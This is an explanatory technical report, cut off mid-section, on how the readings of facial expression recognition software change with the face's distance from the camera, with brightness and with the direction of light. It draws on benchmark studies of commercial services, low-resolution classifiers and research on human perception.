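# Reliability of facial expression recognition under changes in face distance, brightness and viewing angle

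## What an expression reading is and what makes it reliable

Facial expression recognition is software that takes an image or video of a face and returns an emotion label, a set of emotion scores or a set of scores for muscle movements. It needs only an ordinary camera, and developers have put it into driver monitoring, teaching software, healthcare, advertising research and robots. Many of these products are built on the assumption that a person's face shows their emotion. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, found the same assumption in courtrooms, classrooms and psychiatric clinics. A reading is what the software outputs for one frame or one stretch of video. The downstream system is the AI system that takes the reading as input, such as a chatbot, a tutor or a car.

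Much of the field's vocabulary comes from psychology. In 1978 Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which breaks a visible expression into numbered muscle movements. People train for weeks to apply it by eye, and the work is slow and costly, so researchers tried to automate it. Early programs measured skin texture and face shape with formulas engineers designed by hand. Over the past decade, neural networks that learn their own features from large collections of labelled faces have largely replaced those formulas.

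A camera image of a face depends on distance, lighting and viewing angle as well as expression. Moving a lamp, for example, changes the pixels even if the person's smile stays the same. An expression reading is reliable to the extent that it doesn't change when only the distance, lighting or angle does.

### One frame, from camera to label

Suppose someone smiles faintly at a laptop. The webcam turns the light into a grid of pixels, and every later step in reading the expression uses only those pixels.

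OpenFace 3.0, an open-source toolkit from Carnegie Mellon University and MIT, is an example of how the rest of the chain works. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that starts with a face detector, which returns a box around each face it finds, together with a confidence score. If the detector finds no face, processing stops and the frame has no reading.

Next comes alignment: the software turns and scales the picture so that the eyes, nose and mouth land in roughly standard places. A second network then locates landmarks, which are fixed points such as the corners of the lips or the edges of the eyelids. For each landmark it produces a heatmap, a grid of weights that add up to one, with more weight where the landmark is more likely to be. The final coordinate is the weighted average of all positions:

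x̂ = Σ pᵢxᵢ

Here pᵢ is the weight at position xᵢ. A sharp heatmap and a smeared one both yield a single point, so later steps receive a precise-looking coordinate even when the network had little evidence for it. Other systems find the landmarks first and use them to align the face.

The face crop is the part of the image around the detected face, resized to a fixed number of pixels. One version of AffectNet, a large collection of labelled faces that many researchers train on, has every image at 224 by 224 pixels. Resizing makes a distant face the same size as one that filled half the frame, but the distant face has much less detail.

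The classifier turns the crop into a score for each emotion category, and the category with the highest score is the top label. In OpenFace 3.0, a network first trained to tell people apart condenses the crop into a list of numbers. The toolkit joins that list to the landmarks, and a final layer uses both to pick one of eight emotions.

The faint smile might score 0.46 for happiness, 0.41 for neutral and 0.13 across the other labels, which makes happiness the top label. If the room gets slightly darker, happiness might fall to 0.43 and neutral rise to 0.44. Each of these scores changes by only 0.03, but a downstream system that receives only the label now gets neutral instead of happiness.

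Each step works on the output of the one before it, so a small early error can affect the later steps. If the box around the face is too low, the crop shifts, and the chin appears where the mouth was in the classifier's training pictures.

### Categories, action units, scales and head rotations

Most classifiers choose among anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral, and some add contempt. These categories are the most familiar type of output and also the least detailed.

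An action unit (AU) is one visible movement in FACS. In AU12 the lip corners pull up, and in AU6 the cheeks rise. Together they make the textbook happy face. Software can report whether an AU is present or estimate its strength. The strength scale usually runs from 0 to 5, according to *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind an open-source toolkit from November 2026. An AU has no emotional meaning of its own, because FACS describes a movement without giving its cause.

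Valence and arousal are continuous scales, typically from -1 to 1, for how pleasant and how activated a state appears. Irritation and boredom both have negative valence, but irritation has higher arousal. A small disturbance shifts these scores slightly, whereas a top label either stays the same or switches to a different one.

A head can turn left or right (yaw), nod up or down (pitch), or tilt towards a shoulder (roll). Roll keeps the whole face in view, so alignment can largely undo it by rotating the image. Yaw and pitch foreshorten the face and hide parts of it, and rotating the image cannot recover those parts.

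Head position can also be part of an expression. Barrett and colleagues reproduce a list of proposed expressions in which pride includes a raised head and shame a lowered one. Software that treated all head movement as noise would discard part of these expressions.

### Reliability and validity

A reading is reliable if it stays the same for the same expression when the distance, light or angle changes, and valid if it matches what the person feels. A program that returned "neutral" for every face would be perfectly reliable but useless. It is harder for a program to be valid but unreliable, because when two readings of the same moment contradict each other, at least one must be wrong.

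Psychologists use the word "reliability" differently, which causes confusion when the two literatures are read together. Barrett and colleagues use it to mean how regularly an emotion comes with its expected face, for instance how often angry people scowl. Their usage describes how people behave, whereas the reliability of a reading describes how cameras and software perform.

Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between types of software in *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*. They define expression recognition as trying to identify the expression a face shows, and "facial affect recognition" as trying to infer the state behind it, such as felt emotion, pain or depression. The form of a product's output does not show which of the two it attempts. A valence score of -0.4, for example, can describe either how unpleasant a face looks or how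 bad the person feels.

Scoring a reading requires a correct answer to compare it with, and no source of correct answers is fully satisfactory. One source is posed emotion, where a photographer asks a model to look angry and labels the picture as anger. The label then records the instruction, and even skilled performers do not follow such instructions uniformly. *Professional actors demonstrate variability* examined photographs of actors who posed in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotion categories. Only fear, happiness and surprise came with moderately consistent and distinctive facial movements.

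Many large training collections use observers' judgement as the standard. Annotators label photographs from the internet without being able to know what the people in them felt, and annotators on different projects choose labels differently. In *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026) trained a network called POSTER++ on one such collection, RAF-DB. It labelled 92% of that collection's test pictures correctly, but its accuracy on AffectNet was 49%. Some of that drop must come from differences between the pictures themselves, but Jamróz and colleagues also attribute it to labelling conventions, because the average face given a particular emotion label varies from one collection to the next.

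Self-report, which means asking people what they feel, comes closest to validity as defined above, but it depends on their candour and on their having words for the feeling. A large study along these lines, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, covered 45,231 videos of people's reactions. Its software extracted the face once per second and averaged 36 facial-movement scores over each video, so the results describe entire reactions and give little information about any single frame. For action units, the usual reference is a trained FACS coder. Electrodes on the skin can detect contractions too slight to see, but most people tolerate only a few electrodes.

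Researchers dispute whether a face can reveal a feeling at all, to software or to people. Proponents of the basic-emotion view hold that evolution gave humans a small set of emotions, each with a typical facial pattern. They accept that people add movements, leave some out, or mask a feeling because manners require it. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* recounts the classic evidence, in which members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea recognised Americans' posed expressions and Americans recognised theirs. Researchers have since replicated cross-cultural recognition of such expressions more than a hundred times, according to *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding*. Barrett and colleagues accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but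 conclude that the link is too weak, and varies too much across people, situations and cultures, for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face. In a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, Barrett said that people scowl on average about 25% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they concentrate or have a stomach ache. In an article in the same journal as Barrett and colleagues' paper, Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner, Disa Sauter and Jessica Tracy abandoned the idea that six emotions each match one expression, but held that expressions are meaningful and proposed measuring voice, body and head movements along with the face.

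Software that detects scowls perfectly can still be wrong about anger most of the time, because scowling and anger are only loosely linked. Suppose a person is angry in 10% of the moments on camera, and scowls in 25% of the angry moments and 5% of the others. The 25% is Barrett's figure, and the other two are invented for illustration. Out of 1,000 moments, the person would scowl in 25 of the 100 angry ones and 45 of the other 900. A perfect scowl detector would flag all 70 scowls and be right about anger in 25 of them, or 36%, and better lighting would not raise that percentage.

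Reliability is easier to measure because it only requires comparing two readings of the same expression under different conditions, without deciding what the person felt.

### Bias and noise

A bathroom scale on a thick carpet may read two kilos too low every morning. This consistent error is called bias. The last digit also flickers as the person on the scale shifts their weight, and this variation is called noise. Averaging ten readings in a row removes most of the noise, but the bias remains until someone moves the scale off the carpet.

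For an emotion score or an action-unit score, the same split looks like this:

reading in frame *t* = *r* + *b*(*c*) + *nₜ*

The term *r* is the reading the expression would get in reference conditions, such as a close, frontal, evenly lit face. The bias *b*(*c*) is the error added by the actual viewing conditions *c*, and *nₜ* is the noise in that frame. A lamp to one side of the desk or a laptop camera that points up at the face can add the same bias to every frame while it stays in place. Sensor grain and small jumps of the face box add noise that differs from frame to frame. A time-averaged reading, which combines many frames, has less noise but the same bias.

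Whether an error stays steady or varies over time therefore matters as much as its size. If a person turns their head 30 degrees towards a second monitor for an hour, the error is steady throughout. If they keep glancing back and forth, the error comes and goes, and part of it may cancel out in a long average.

The equation also doesn't account for the possibility that the reference reading *r* is wrong. If a classifier mistakes a frightened face for a surprised one in both good studio light and dim light, its reading is consistent but wrong.

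### Counting mistakes: the 2021 benchmark

The software can fail on a labelled image by finding no face, or by finding the face and choosing the wrong label. Three figures distinguish these failures. The detection rate is the share of images in which the software finds a face and returns a reading. Overall accuracy is the share of all images labelled correctly, with missed faces counted as wrong. Accuracy on detected faces is overall accuracy divided by the detection rate.

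Two programs with the same overall accuracy can give a downstream system different numbers of wrong labels. For example, one program is given 1,000 pictures, each showing one face. It finds 800 faces and labels 600 of them correctly, so its detection rate is 80%, its overall accuracy is 60% and its accuracy on detected faces is 75%. Another program finds all 1,000 faces and also labels 600 correctly, so its overall accuracy is also 60%. The first program returns 200 wrong labels and leaves 200 pictures unlabelled, which the downstream system can detect. The second returns 400 wrong labels, which the system can't distinguish from correct ones.

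*Benchmarking Commercial Emotion-Detection Systems using Realistic Distortions of Facial Image Datasets* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applied this accounting most widely to commercial products. It tested Amazon Rekognition, Baidu, Face++, Microsoft Azure and Affectiva. Picture quality was a practical concern because, in an earlier two-week study of 11 smartphone users, the front camera had the full face in view only 29% of the time.

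They started with 838 posed, frontal photographs from three research databases. The photographs show about 119 people displaying the six standard emotions and a neutral face, with between 118 and 122 pictures for each expression. This even spread matters because happy and neutral faces dominate collections from the internet, where a classifier can reach a respectable accuracy while failing on fear and disgust. In tests by Jamróz and colleagues, POSTER++ had an accuracy of 73% on one such collection but only 0.50 out of 1 on a score that gives every emotion equal weight.

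Yang and colleagues sent each photograph to each service, took the emotion with the highest score as the answer, and marked it correct, incorrect or missed. They could see only the models' inputs and outputs. The services also returned different kinds of scores. Amazon gave a confidence from 0 to 100, Baidu a probability from 0 to 1, and Microsoft an "intensity" from 0 to 1. A 0.6 from one vendor need not mean the same as a 60 from another, so the researchers could compare only the top label across all five services.

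Results on the unaltered photographs, in per cent:

| Service | Overall accuracy | Detection rate | Happy faces correct | Angry faces correct | Fearful faces correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 95.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.7 | 90.0 |
| Amazon | 86.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 77.1 | 68.3 |
| Microsoft | 84.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 48.4 | 62.5 |
| Face++ | 81.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 48.4 | 49.2 |
| Affectiva | 67.0 | 97.4 | 94.2 | 50.8 | 7.5 |

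Face detection was hardly a problem under these conditions. Only Affectiva missed any faces, and its accuracy on those it detected was 68.8% (overall accuracy divided by detection rate). For the other four systems, accuracy on detected faces equals overall accuracy.

Affectiva's 67.0% also needs correcting before it can be compared with the other figures. The service had no neutral label, and the figure matches its number of correct answers only if the total is the 719 pictures that show an emotion. Over all 838 pictures, counting every neutral face as a failure, its accuracy would be about 57.5%.

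In earlier studies, human judges scored between 82% and 85% on photographs of this kind, so three of the services matched or beat them and Face++ was just behind. The comparison makes the software look somewhat better than it is, because the photographs show deliberate, textbook expressions. A correct answer is one that matches the posed expression, which is evidence of what the face displays but little evidence of what the person feels.

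The averages also hide large differences between emotions. Even in studio pictures, without dimmed lighting or turned heads, Microsoft and Face++ each recognized fewer than half of the angry faces and usually mislabeled the rest as neutral. Every service except Baidu tended to mistake fear for surprise.

These scores apply only to the software versions that were tested. Yang and colleagues expected the vendors to update their models regularly, and Wu and colleagues' 2026 list of commercial platforms includes a newer version of Affectiva's engine, AFFDEX 2.0. A vendor may since have retrained its classifier or withdrawn its emotion labels, so the table doesn't show how the five vendors' current products perform. The scores are still useful as a baseline because the second half of the benchmark repeats the test on damaged copies of the same pictures.

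There are 21,788 of those copies, 26 for each photograph. Of each 26, six are rotated, eight show only part of the face, six are darker or brighter, three are blurred and three have added grain. The expression in each copy is identical to the one in the original, so any change in the answer comes from the alteration. This makes the test a direct one of reliability, but only on edited files. Each copy also has only one alteration, whereas a dim room tends to add grain and blur as well as darkness. The rotated copies are flat pictures turned clockwise or anticlockwise, which reproduces roll but not yaw or pitch. None of the 26 alterations moves the face further from the camera.

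## How distance from the camera changes the reading

Moving away from a camera makes a face smaller in the picture, and geometry gives the amount. Imagine the light from the face passing through a single point in the lens and landing on the sensor behind it. The face and its image form two triangles of the same shape, so doubling the distance halves the width of the image:

face width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real face width ÷ distance

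Manufacturers rarely state the focal length in pixels, but it equals half the image width divided by the tangent of half the horizontal field of view. For a laptop camera with an image 1,280 pixels wide and a 60-degree horizontal field of view, this is 640 ÷ tan 30°, or about 1,109 pixels. A face 15 cm wide at 1 m therefore covers 1,109 × 0.15 ÷ 1, or about 166 pixels. The last column below shows how far a lip corner moves in the image when it rises 5 mm on the face, a distance chosen for illustration.

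| Distance | Face width (pixels) | Width of face per pixel | A 5 mm lip movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 333 | 0.5 mm | 11 pixels |
| 1 m | 166 | 0.9 mm | 5.5 pixels |
| 2 m | 83 | 1.8 mm | 2.8 pixels |
| 3 m | 55 | 2.7 mm | 1.8 pixels |

Distance adds noise as well as bias. If the software misplaces a lip corner by one pixel of the original image, the error on the real face is about half a millimetre at 0.5 m but nearly 3 mm at 3 m, which is more than half the movement the software is measuring.

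A width of 15 cm suits a face box with some margin around the cheeks. *Additive effects of emotional expression and stimulus size* gives widths of 11.7 to 13.2 cm for European faces, and a face of that size would be only 43 to 49 pixels wide at 3 m. Widening the lens's field of view from 60 to 90 degrees would also shrink the 15 cm face at 1 m from 166 pixels to 96.

### What resizing discards and what it invents

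In the 60-degree camera's picture, a face is 224 pixels wide at 74 cm, 64 pixels at 2.6 m and 48 pixels at 3.5 m. If a classifier takes crops of one of these sizes, the software shrinks faces nearer than the matching distance and enlarges faces further away.

Shrinking a face image discards detail that the camera recorded. To turn a 333-pixel face into a 48-pixel crop, the software merges blocks of about seven by seven pixels into one, and a fine crease beside the eye can disappear. Enlarging an image adds no new information about the face. A 55-pixel face has about 3,000 measured pixels, but a 224-pixel crop needs about 50,000, so the software calculates the rest from neighbouring pixels, which makes the picture smooth.

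A classifier with a 48-pixel input should get nearly the same image of a face at 0.5 m and at 3 m. Its readings may change little with distance, but only because its input lacks fine detail even up close. A classifier with a 224-pixel input gets a sharp image at 0.5 m and a blurred one at 3 m.

Some newer programs use a neural network to predict the missing detail from the sharp faces it was trained on. A wrinkle added this way is a plausible guess and can mislead. *STAR-FER* (Wu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compared several such programs on the RAF-DB collection, with the faces reduced to between a half and an eighth of their original width. An earlier method, FSR-FER, averaged 77.0% accuracy, while a plain network that restored nothing averaged 78.7%. The paper's own program, which restores only selected parts of the face, averaged 80.9%.

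### Which movements disappear first

No one seems to have measured this loss for each action unit, but research on human vision suggests the order in which they are lost. Charbonneau, Duncan and colleagues (2025), in *Facial expression categorization predominantly relies on mid-spatial frequencies*, measured how much detail people need to recognize each expression. They measured detail in cycles per face, the number of light-dark alternations that fit across the face. A furrow between the eyebrows is a finer pattern, with more cycles per face, than a wide-open mouth.

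Twenty observers each judged 4,160 pictures from which a program had removed a random selection of detail levels. Charbonneau and colleagues compared the right answers with the wrong ones to find which levels had helped. The most useful detail centred on about 6 cycles per face for happiness and surprise, 10 for sadness, 12 for disgust, and 13 for anger and fear. The researchers think this is because happiness and surprise stretch or open the mouth, whereas disgust, anger and sadness contract small features by wrinkling the nose, frowning or squinting.

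If software depends on the same features, it should first lose the evidence for AU4 (lowered brows), AU7 (tightened eyelids) and AU9 (wrinkled nose) as distance grows. AU12 (raised lip corners) and AU26 (dropped jaw) should last longer. A camera needs at least two pixels to record one cycle, so 13 cycles require a face at least 26 pixels wide, which the example camera provides out to about 6.4 m. This limit is generous because the observers saw posed expressions at full strength, and a faint frown would disappear at a shorter distance.

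### How small a face can get

Researchers usually test small faces by digitally shrinking photographs. In an early example, *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition Using Features of Salient Facial Patches* (2015) trained and tested classifiers on posed faces between 48 and 192 pixels wide. Even with hand-designed texture features, accuracy fell no lower than 82%, at 48 pixels. The paper also cites earlier work in which lip and eye corners were hard to locate in faces of about that size.

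Recent tests use much smaller pictures. Wu, Gan and colleagues also shrank the 48-pixel pictures in the FERPlus collection and gave them to ResNet-18, a standard image network. The distances in the next table come from the formula above, assuming that the face fills the picture. The last column shows a score that weights every emotion equally.

| Picture width | Equivalent distance | Accuracy | Equal-weight score |
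|---|---|---|---|
| 24 pixels | 7 m | 85.7% | 75.7% |
| 12 pixels | 14 m | 84.0% | 74.0% |
| 8 pixels | 21 m | 80.8% | 68.6% |
| 6 pixels | 28 m | 72.5% | 58.1% |

On these figures, someone at a desk or on a sofa is well within the range where the network performs adequately. The equal-weight score falls further than the accuracy, so losses on the rarer expressions are larger than the overall accuracy shows. When the researchers plotted how the networks grouped RAF-DB faces at an eighth of their original width, happy faces still formed a fairly compact cluster, but neutral and sad faces overlapped considerably.

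A network's training can matter as much as the number of pixels. Shi (2025), in *Global Multiple Extraction Network for Low-Resolution Facial Expression Recognition*, cut FERPlus faces to 12 by 12 pixels and tested several published networks on them. One, MA-Net, labelled 43.3% correctly after training on sharp faces and 70.4% after training on equally small ones. The test pictures were the same both times, so the 27-point gap came from the network's unfamiliarity with small faces, not from information missing from the pixels. On RAF-DB faces of 14 by 14 pixels, the same change of training raised MA-Net's accuracy by 10 points.

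Shi's accuracies are well below the 84.0% in the table for pictures of the same width. The networks in the two papers were trained differently, and Wu, Gan and colleagues used a cleaned test set with seven emotions, so accuracies can be safely compared only within each paper. Buyers of a commercial product usually can't find out how many small faces its developers trained it on.

### Human baselines

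People can also recognize expressions from few pixels. *The resolution of facial expressions of emotion* (2011) found that human recognition suffers in practice only when the picture is smaller than 20 by 30 pixels. The example camera would produce a face 20 pixels wide at about 8 m.

In a second experiment, Charbonneau and colleagues shrank faces on a screen to imitate viewing distances from 1.2 to 38.4 m. Performance fell most between 9.6 and 19.2 m, as the image shrank from 48 to 24 pixels across. Observers' performance fell to half its best at 9.6 m for sadness, 10.6 m for anger, 14.8 m for happiness and 16.8 m for surprise. A webcam can't match those distances, since its image of a face is already down to 48 pixels at 3.5 m.

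The observers' mistakes also favored certain answers, which would count as bias in software. At the greatest distance, they answered "surprise" almost twice as often as surprised faces appeared, and "neutral" about one and a half times as often as neutral faces did.

*Simulated proximity enhances perceptual and physiological responses to emotional facial expressions* describes the evidence on the effect of face size as inconsistent. One study it cites found no change in recognition when faces shrank from the full screen to a sixteenth of it, and another found that emotions were recognisable from up to 100 m away.

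Size can also change how strong an expression looks. In *Viewing distance matter to perceived intensity of facial expressions* (Gerhardsson, Högman and Fischer, 2015), 71 people rated happy and angry faces, and they rated close-up faces as more intense than distant ones. This makes it harder to score software that reports intensity or arousal, because the human ratings it should match depend partly on how large the picture looked to the annotators.

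### Why blur is only an approximation of distance

Blur is another proxy for distance. Yang and colleagues blurred their photographs by mixing each pixel with its neighbours, using a radius of 1, 3 or 10 pixels. The two smaller radii made little difference to most of the five commercial services. At 10 pixels, Baidu's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 52.2%, Microsoft's from 84.7% to 41.8% and Affectiva's from 67.0% to 33.5%. Amazon lost only 3.6 percentage points and Face++ 6.4, so both overtook Baidu.

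All the services except Affectiva still found every face at the strongest blur. Baidu would mislabel 478 of every 1,000 blurred photographs but miss no faces. A downstream system that treats a detected face as a sign of a usable picture would accept all 1,000.

These percentages cannot be converted into distances in metres. A blurred face covers as many pixels as before, so it is still easy to detect, but a detector may miss a distant face. Blurring also smooths away the camera's grain, while a distant face stays grainy because the sensor adds grain to each of the few pixels it covers. The same blur radius removes more detail from a small face than from a large one.

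Shrinking a photograph reduces the number of pixels, but it also averages away grain. *Face Recognition in Low Quality Images* (2018), a survey of software that identifies people, cites research that found shrunken pictures to be a poor substitute for photographs in which the face was originally small. Expression researchers have had little choice but to use shrunken pictures. Shi, for example, shrank existing photographs because no public collection of low-resolution expressions was available.

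### Too close to the camera

At 30 cm the face covers plenty of pixels, but its proportions change because the size of each part in the image depends on that part's distance from the lens. If the nose is 30 cm from the lens and the ears are 12 cm farther back, the camera enlarges the nose (30 + 12) ÷ 30 = 1.4 times as much as the ears. At 1.5 m the ratio is only 1.08. Alignment can't correct this distortion because it scales the whole face by a single factor.

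*State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022), a review written for face recognition, calls the distortion of faces photographed at close range the "selfie effect". It does not measure how the distortion affects expression readings, and published measurements of this appear to be lacking. The mouth is a plausible source of error because it is closer to the lens than the edges of the face. Software that compares the width of the mouth with the width of the face would find a relatively wider mouth at 30 cm than at 1.5 m, and might mistake part of the difference for a smile.

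Closeness alone doesn't seem to confuse people. *How Interpersonal Distance Between Avatar and Human Influences Facial Affect Recognition* reports a virtual-reality experiment in which participants who saw avatars from the front recognised 94.8% of their expressions at 35 cm and 90.8% at 55 cm. But virtual reality shows the avatar in the perspective a viewer would expect at that distance, whereas a classifier gets a flat face crop that doesn't indicate how far away the camera was.

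At close range, the face may also not fit in the picture. If the example camera's image is 720 pixels high, it covers only about 19 cm from top to bottom at 30 cm from the camera. An adult head is taller than that, so the frame cuts off the forehead, the chin or both.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of such cuts by shifting faces partly out of the picture. The table gives overall accuracy, then detection rate, both in per cent.

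| Service | Whole face | Bottom quarter missing | Bottom half missing | Top half missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 86.8 / 100 | 56.9 / 100 | 20.4 / 99.8 | 54.9 / 100 |
| Baidu | 95.8 / 100 | 72.9 / 100 | 29.4 / 58.2 | 58.5 / 90.3 |
| Face++ | 81.5 / 100 | 61.3 / 100 | 25.8 / 99.5 | 47.0 / 95.2 |
| Microsoft | 84.7 / 100 | 50.5 / 96.8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Affectiva | 67.0 / 97.4 | 7.0 / 12.9 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.3 |

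The lower face matters most. Every service lost at least 20 points when the bottom quarter of the face was missing. When a quarter was missing from one side instead, Amazon, Baidu and Face++ lost less than 5 points, and Microsoft improved slightly. The two sides of a face carry much the same information, but no other part of the face can replace the mouth.

With the bottom half missing, Amazon still found nearly every face, but its accuracy was 20.4%, not far above the 14% expected from random guessing among seven emotions. Microsoft found no faces, so it scored lower but returned no wrong labels. Baidu fell between them, returning a reading for 58.2% of the pictures, and about half of those readings were correct.

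### Tests at real distances

There is very little direct evidence on distance. No controlled study appears to have recorded the same expressions at several measured distances and compared the software's readings.

Wu, Gan and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of distance, using a single video in which the face changed size continuously and was about 27 pixels across at its smallest. Across 913 pairs of neighbouring frames, the top expression label changed in 10.1% of pairs with their own program, 11.2% with another program, SR-FER, and 19.7% with a third, FSR-FER. The paper doesn't give separate rates for the near and far parts of the video, so it's unclear how many of these changes were due to distance.

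Kambham, Johnson and Kambham (2025) describe a program in *Emotion Detection and Music Recommendation System* that photographs its user every three seconds, labels the facial expression with the open-source library DeepFace and plays music to match. They write that the user should be no more than 2 feet 6 inches (76 cm) from the camera for best results. They report no measurements at different distances, so this is an observation about one installation. At 76 cm the example camera would record a face 218 pixels wide, far larger than the faces that caused problems in the shrinking tests. If their camera was similar, a shortage of pixels probably doesn't explain the limit, but the face detector or the light from the screen might.

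Research on where people look offers a better model for future work. In *Exploration of factors affecting webcam-based automated gaze coding*, Hagihara, Zaadnoordijk and colleagues (2024) seated 60 adults in front of a webcam in Dublin or Tokyo. Each person sat in all 27 combinations of three distances (30, 60 and 90 cm), three positions (the centre and 24 cm to either side) and three head angles (upright and tilted each way). The only light was a desk lamp, placed in front of a third of the participants, to the left of another third and to the right of the rest.

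In each combination, a recorded voice called out 20 numbers and the participant looked at the matching discs on the wall, so the researchers knew the correct answer for every clip. They ran two gaze-reading programs on the videos and estimated the effect of each factor separately.

With a medium-sized screen, the odds that the program iCatcher+ read gaze correctly were about 20% lower at 60 cm than at 30 cm, and 26% lower at 90 cm. It still found the face in 99.9% of frames. The other program, OWLET, found faces slightly more often at 60 and 90 cm than at 30 cm. Moving back from the camera can therefore improve face detection but make gaze readings less accurate. These figures don't carry over to expressions, because reading gaze depends on tiny shifts of the pupils.

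An expression study could copy the layout, but people can't produce exactly the same smile 27 times, even though they can look at the same disc repeatedly. To keep the expression constant, several cameras could film one smile from different distances at the same moment, or a single camera could film a printed photograph as it moves back. Because the photograph is flat, it would leave out the close-range distortion of a real face.

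A first test might not need new recordings. Of the 60 participants, 47 agreed to make their videos public, and nobody had asked them to show any emotion. If an expression classifier gave these faces systematically different scores at 30 and 90 cm, distance would be the likely cause, because participants went through the positions in the same cycle but started at different points.

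## How brightness and the direction of light change the reading

The amount of light determines how bright and grainy the picture of a face is, and the direction of the light determines where the shadows fall. Two people with the same webcam, smile and distance from the lens can get different readings because one faces a window and the other has it behind them.

### From lamp to pixel value

Engineers measure the light that falls on a surface in lux. The signal a camera records from a patch of skin is proportional to

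light on the face × share the skin reflects × exposure time × gain ÷ (f-number)²

Exposure time is how long the sensor collects light for one frame. Gain is how much the camera amplifies the result (the ISO setting in photography). The f-number describes the lens opening, which is fixed in most webcams. The camera then converts the signal to a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). This conversion brightens the darker tones, typically by raising the light to the power 1/2.2, so a quarter of the light gives about 53% of the pixel value.

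In a dim room, the camera can compensate with more gain or a longer exposure, but a longer exposure blurs anything that moves. If a head half a metre from the 60-degree laptop camera drifts sideways at 10 cm per second, it moves 4 pixels during a 1/60-second exposure and 15 pixels during a 1/15-second exposure. A lip corner that rises 5 mm moves only 11 pixels at that distance, so the longer exposure blurs the mouth by more than the movement the software is supposed to measure.

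More gain brightens the picture but leaves it grainy. Light arrives as separate particles called photons, and the number that lands on a pixel varies randomly by about the square root of the average. The count varies by about 1% for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons per frame and by about 10% for one that collects 100. Gain multiplies the variation along with the signal, so the percentage stays the same.

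Too much light causes clipping, because no pixel value can exceed 255. If two neighbouring patches of forehead would need values of 270 and 310, both become 255 and the wrinkle between them disappears. Darkening the picture afterwards doesn't bring the wrinkle back, because both patches turn the same grey.

In *Evaluating the Influence of Room Illumination on Camera-Based Physiological Measurements*, Williams, Francombe and Murphy (2023) give enough detail to follow one such adjustment. They filmed people watching television at three levels of room light. The exposure time stayed at 1/60 of a second and only the gain changed. The last two columns give light multiplied by gain, which shows how bright the face should appear.

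| Room light | Lux at the viewer, white screen | Lux at the viewer, black screen | Gain (ISO) | Light × gain, white screen | Light × gain, black screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 270 | 192 | 400 | 108,000 | 76,800 |
| Medium | 93 | 23 | 1,600 | 148,800 | 36,800 |
| Dark | 20 | 0 | 6,400 | 128,000 | 0 |

While the television showed white, the camera's gain made up for the missing light, and the three pictures were about equally bright. But the dark-room picture was made from 13.5 times less light, so its photon noise was about 3.7 times larger relative to the signal. When the screen went black, the dark room had no light to amplify, and the software returned no reading for some of those frames.

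Ordinary rooms are closer to the medium setting than to the bright one. *Turn Your Face Into An Attack Surface* (2026) reports 36 to 131 lux in a meeting room, a corridor, a laboratory, a dormitory and a classroom, measured with the meter held upright like a face. But lux alone doesn't determine the picture. With the robot camera in *E-VLA* (2026), most pixels were below 20 out of 255 under 75 lux, a level at which Williams and colleagues' camera still produced usable video.

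### A face in front of a window

Automatic exposure adjusts exposure time and gain until the picture reaches a preset average brightness. Suppose a window fills half the frame and is ten times as bright as everything else, including the face. The average is then 5.5 times the brightness of the face, and the camera cuts the exposure to less than a fifth of what it would use with the curtains closed. This lowers the pixel value of a cheek from, for example, 150 to about 69.

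A lux meter held next to the face would not detect the problem, because the light on the face hasn't changed. The reading can also change while the person stays still. If someone half closes the curtains and the window shrinks to a quarter of the frame, the brightness of the same cheek in the image rises from 69 to 88.

Noldus (2026), the maker of the expression software FaceReader, advises users to set the camera's brightness and contrast by hand and to ignore how the background looks. A window in the background then shows as plain white, which doesn't affect the reading because the software doesn't use that part of the image.

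### Shadows and folds

A matte surface is brightest when light hits it head-on, and it dims with the cosine of the angle as the light moves to the side. If the two walls of a furrow between the eyebrows slope 20 degrees in opposite directions, a lamp straight ahead lights each wall to cos 20°, or 0.94, of its maximum brightness, and the furrow barely shows. With the lamp 60 degrees to one side, one wall is at cos 40° (0.77) and the other at cos 80° (0.17), so the furrow appears as a dark line.

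Side light brings out vertical creases, such as the one between lowered brows (AU4). Light from above brings out horizontal creases, such as the forehead lines that appear when the eyebrows rise. A ceiling lamp also casts shadows under the brows, nose and lower lip, even when the face is still. Software could mistake the dark band under the brows for a frown, while soft light from the front could hide a real frown.

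In *UIBVFEDPlus-Light*, Mascaró-Oliver, Amengual-Alcover and colleagues (2023) rendered 100 virtual characters with 33 expressions each, lit from above or below with weak or strong contrast. They trained a small neural network on the faces lit from above with weak contrast, and it was 93% accurate under that lighting. They then tested it on the same faces under the other three lighting conditions.

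The network recognised surprise about 80% of the time at either contrast when the light came from above, but 0–1% of the time when it came from below. The researchers examined one surprised face lit from below, which the network had labelled as sadness based on the mouth and chin. They suspect that the light darkened the inside of the open mouth and made it resemble the stretched mouth of a crying face.

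The network was trained without any faces lit from below, and the collection has six versions of sadness but only one of surprise, so a commercial product might do better. The result still matters for anyone using a phone or laptop in a dark room, where the screen is often the main light and sits below the face. People seem less sensitive to the direction of light. Mascaró-Oliver and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 15 viewers judged animated characters. The direction of the main light made no difference to how intense the emotions looked, but happy characters looked happier in bright scenes and sad ones looked sadder in dark scenes.

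Repeating the test on real people should be possible with Multi-PIE, a collection of photographs from 15 cameras under 18 different lights.

### Darkening and brightening the same photographs

The commercial benchmark by Yang and colleagues changes the brightness of finished photographs without moving the shadows from the studio lamps, so it tests the amount of light separately from its direction. The table gives overall accuracy, then detection rate, in per cent.

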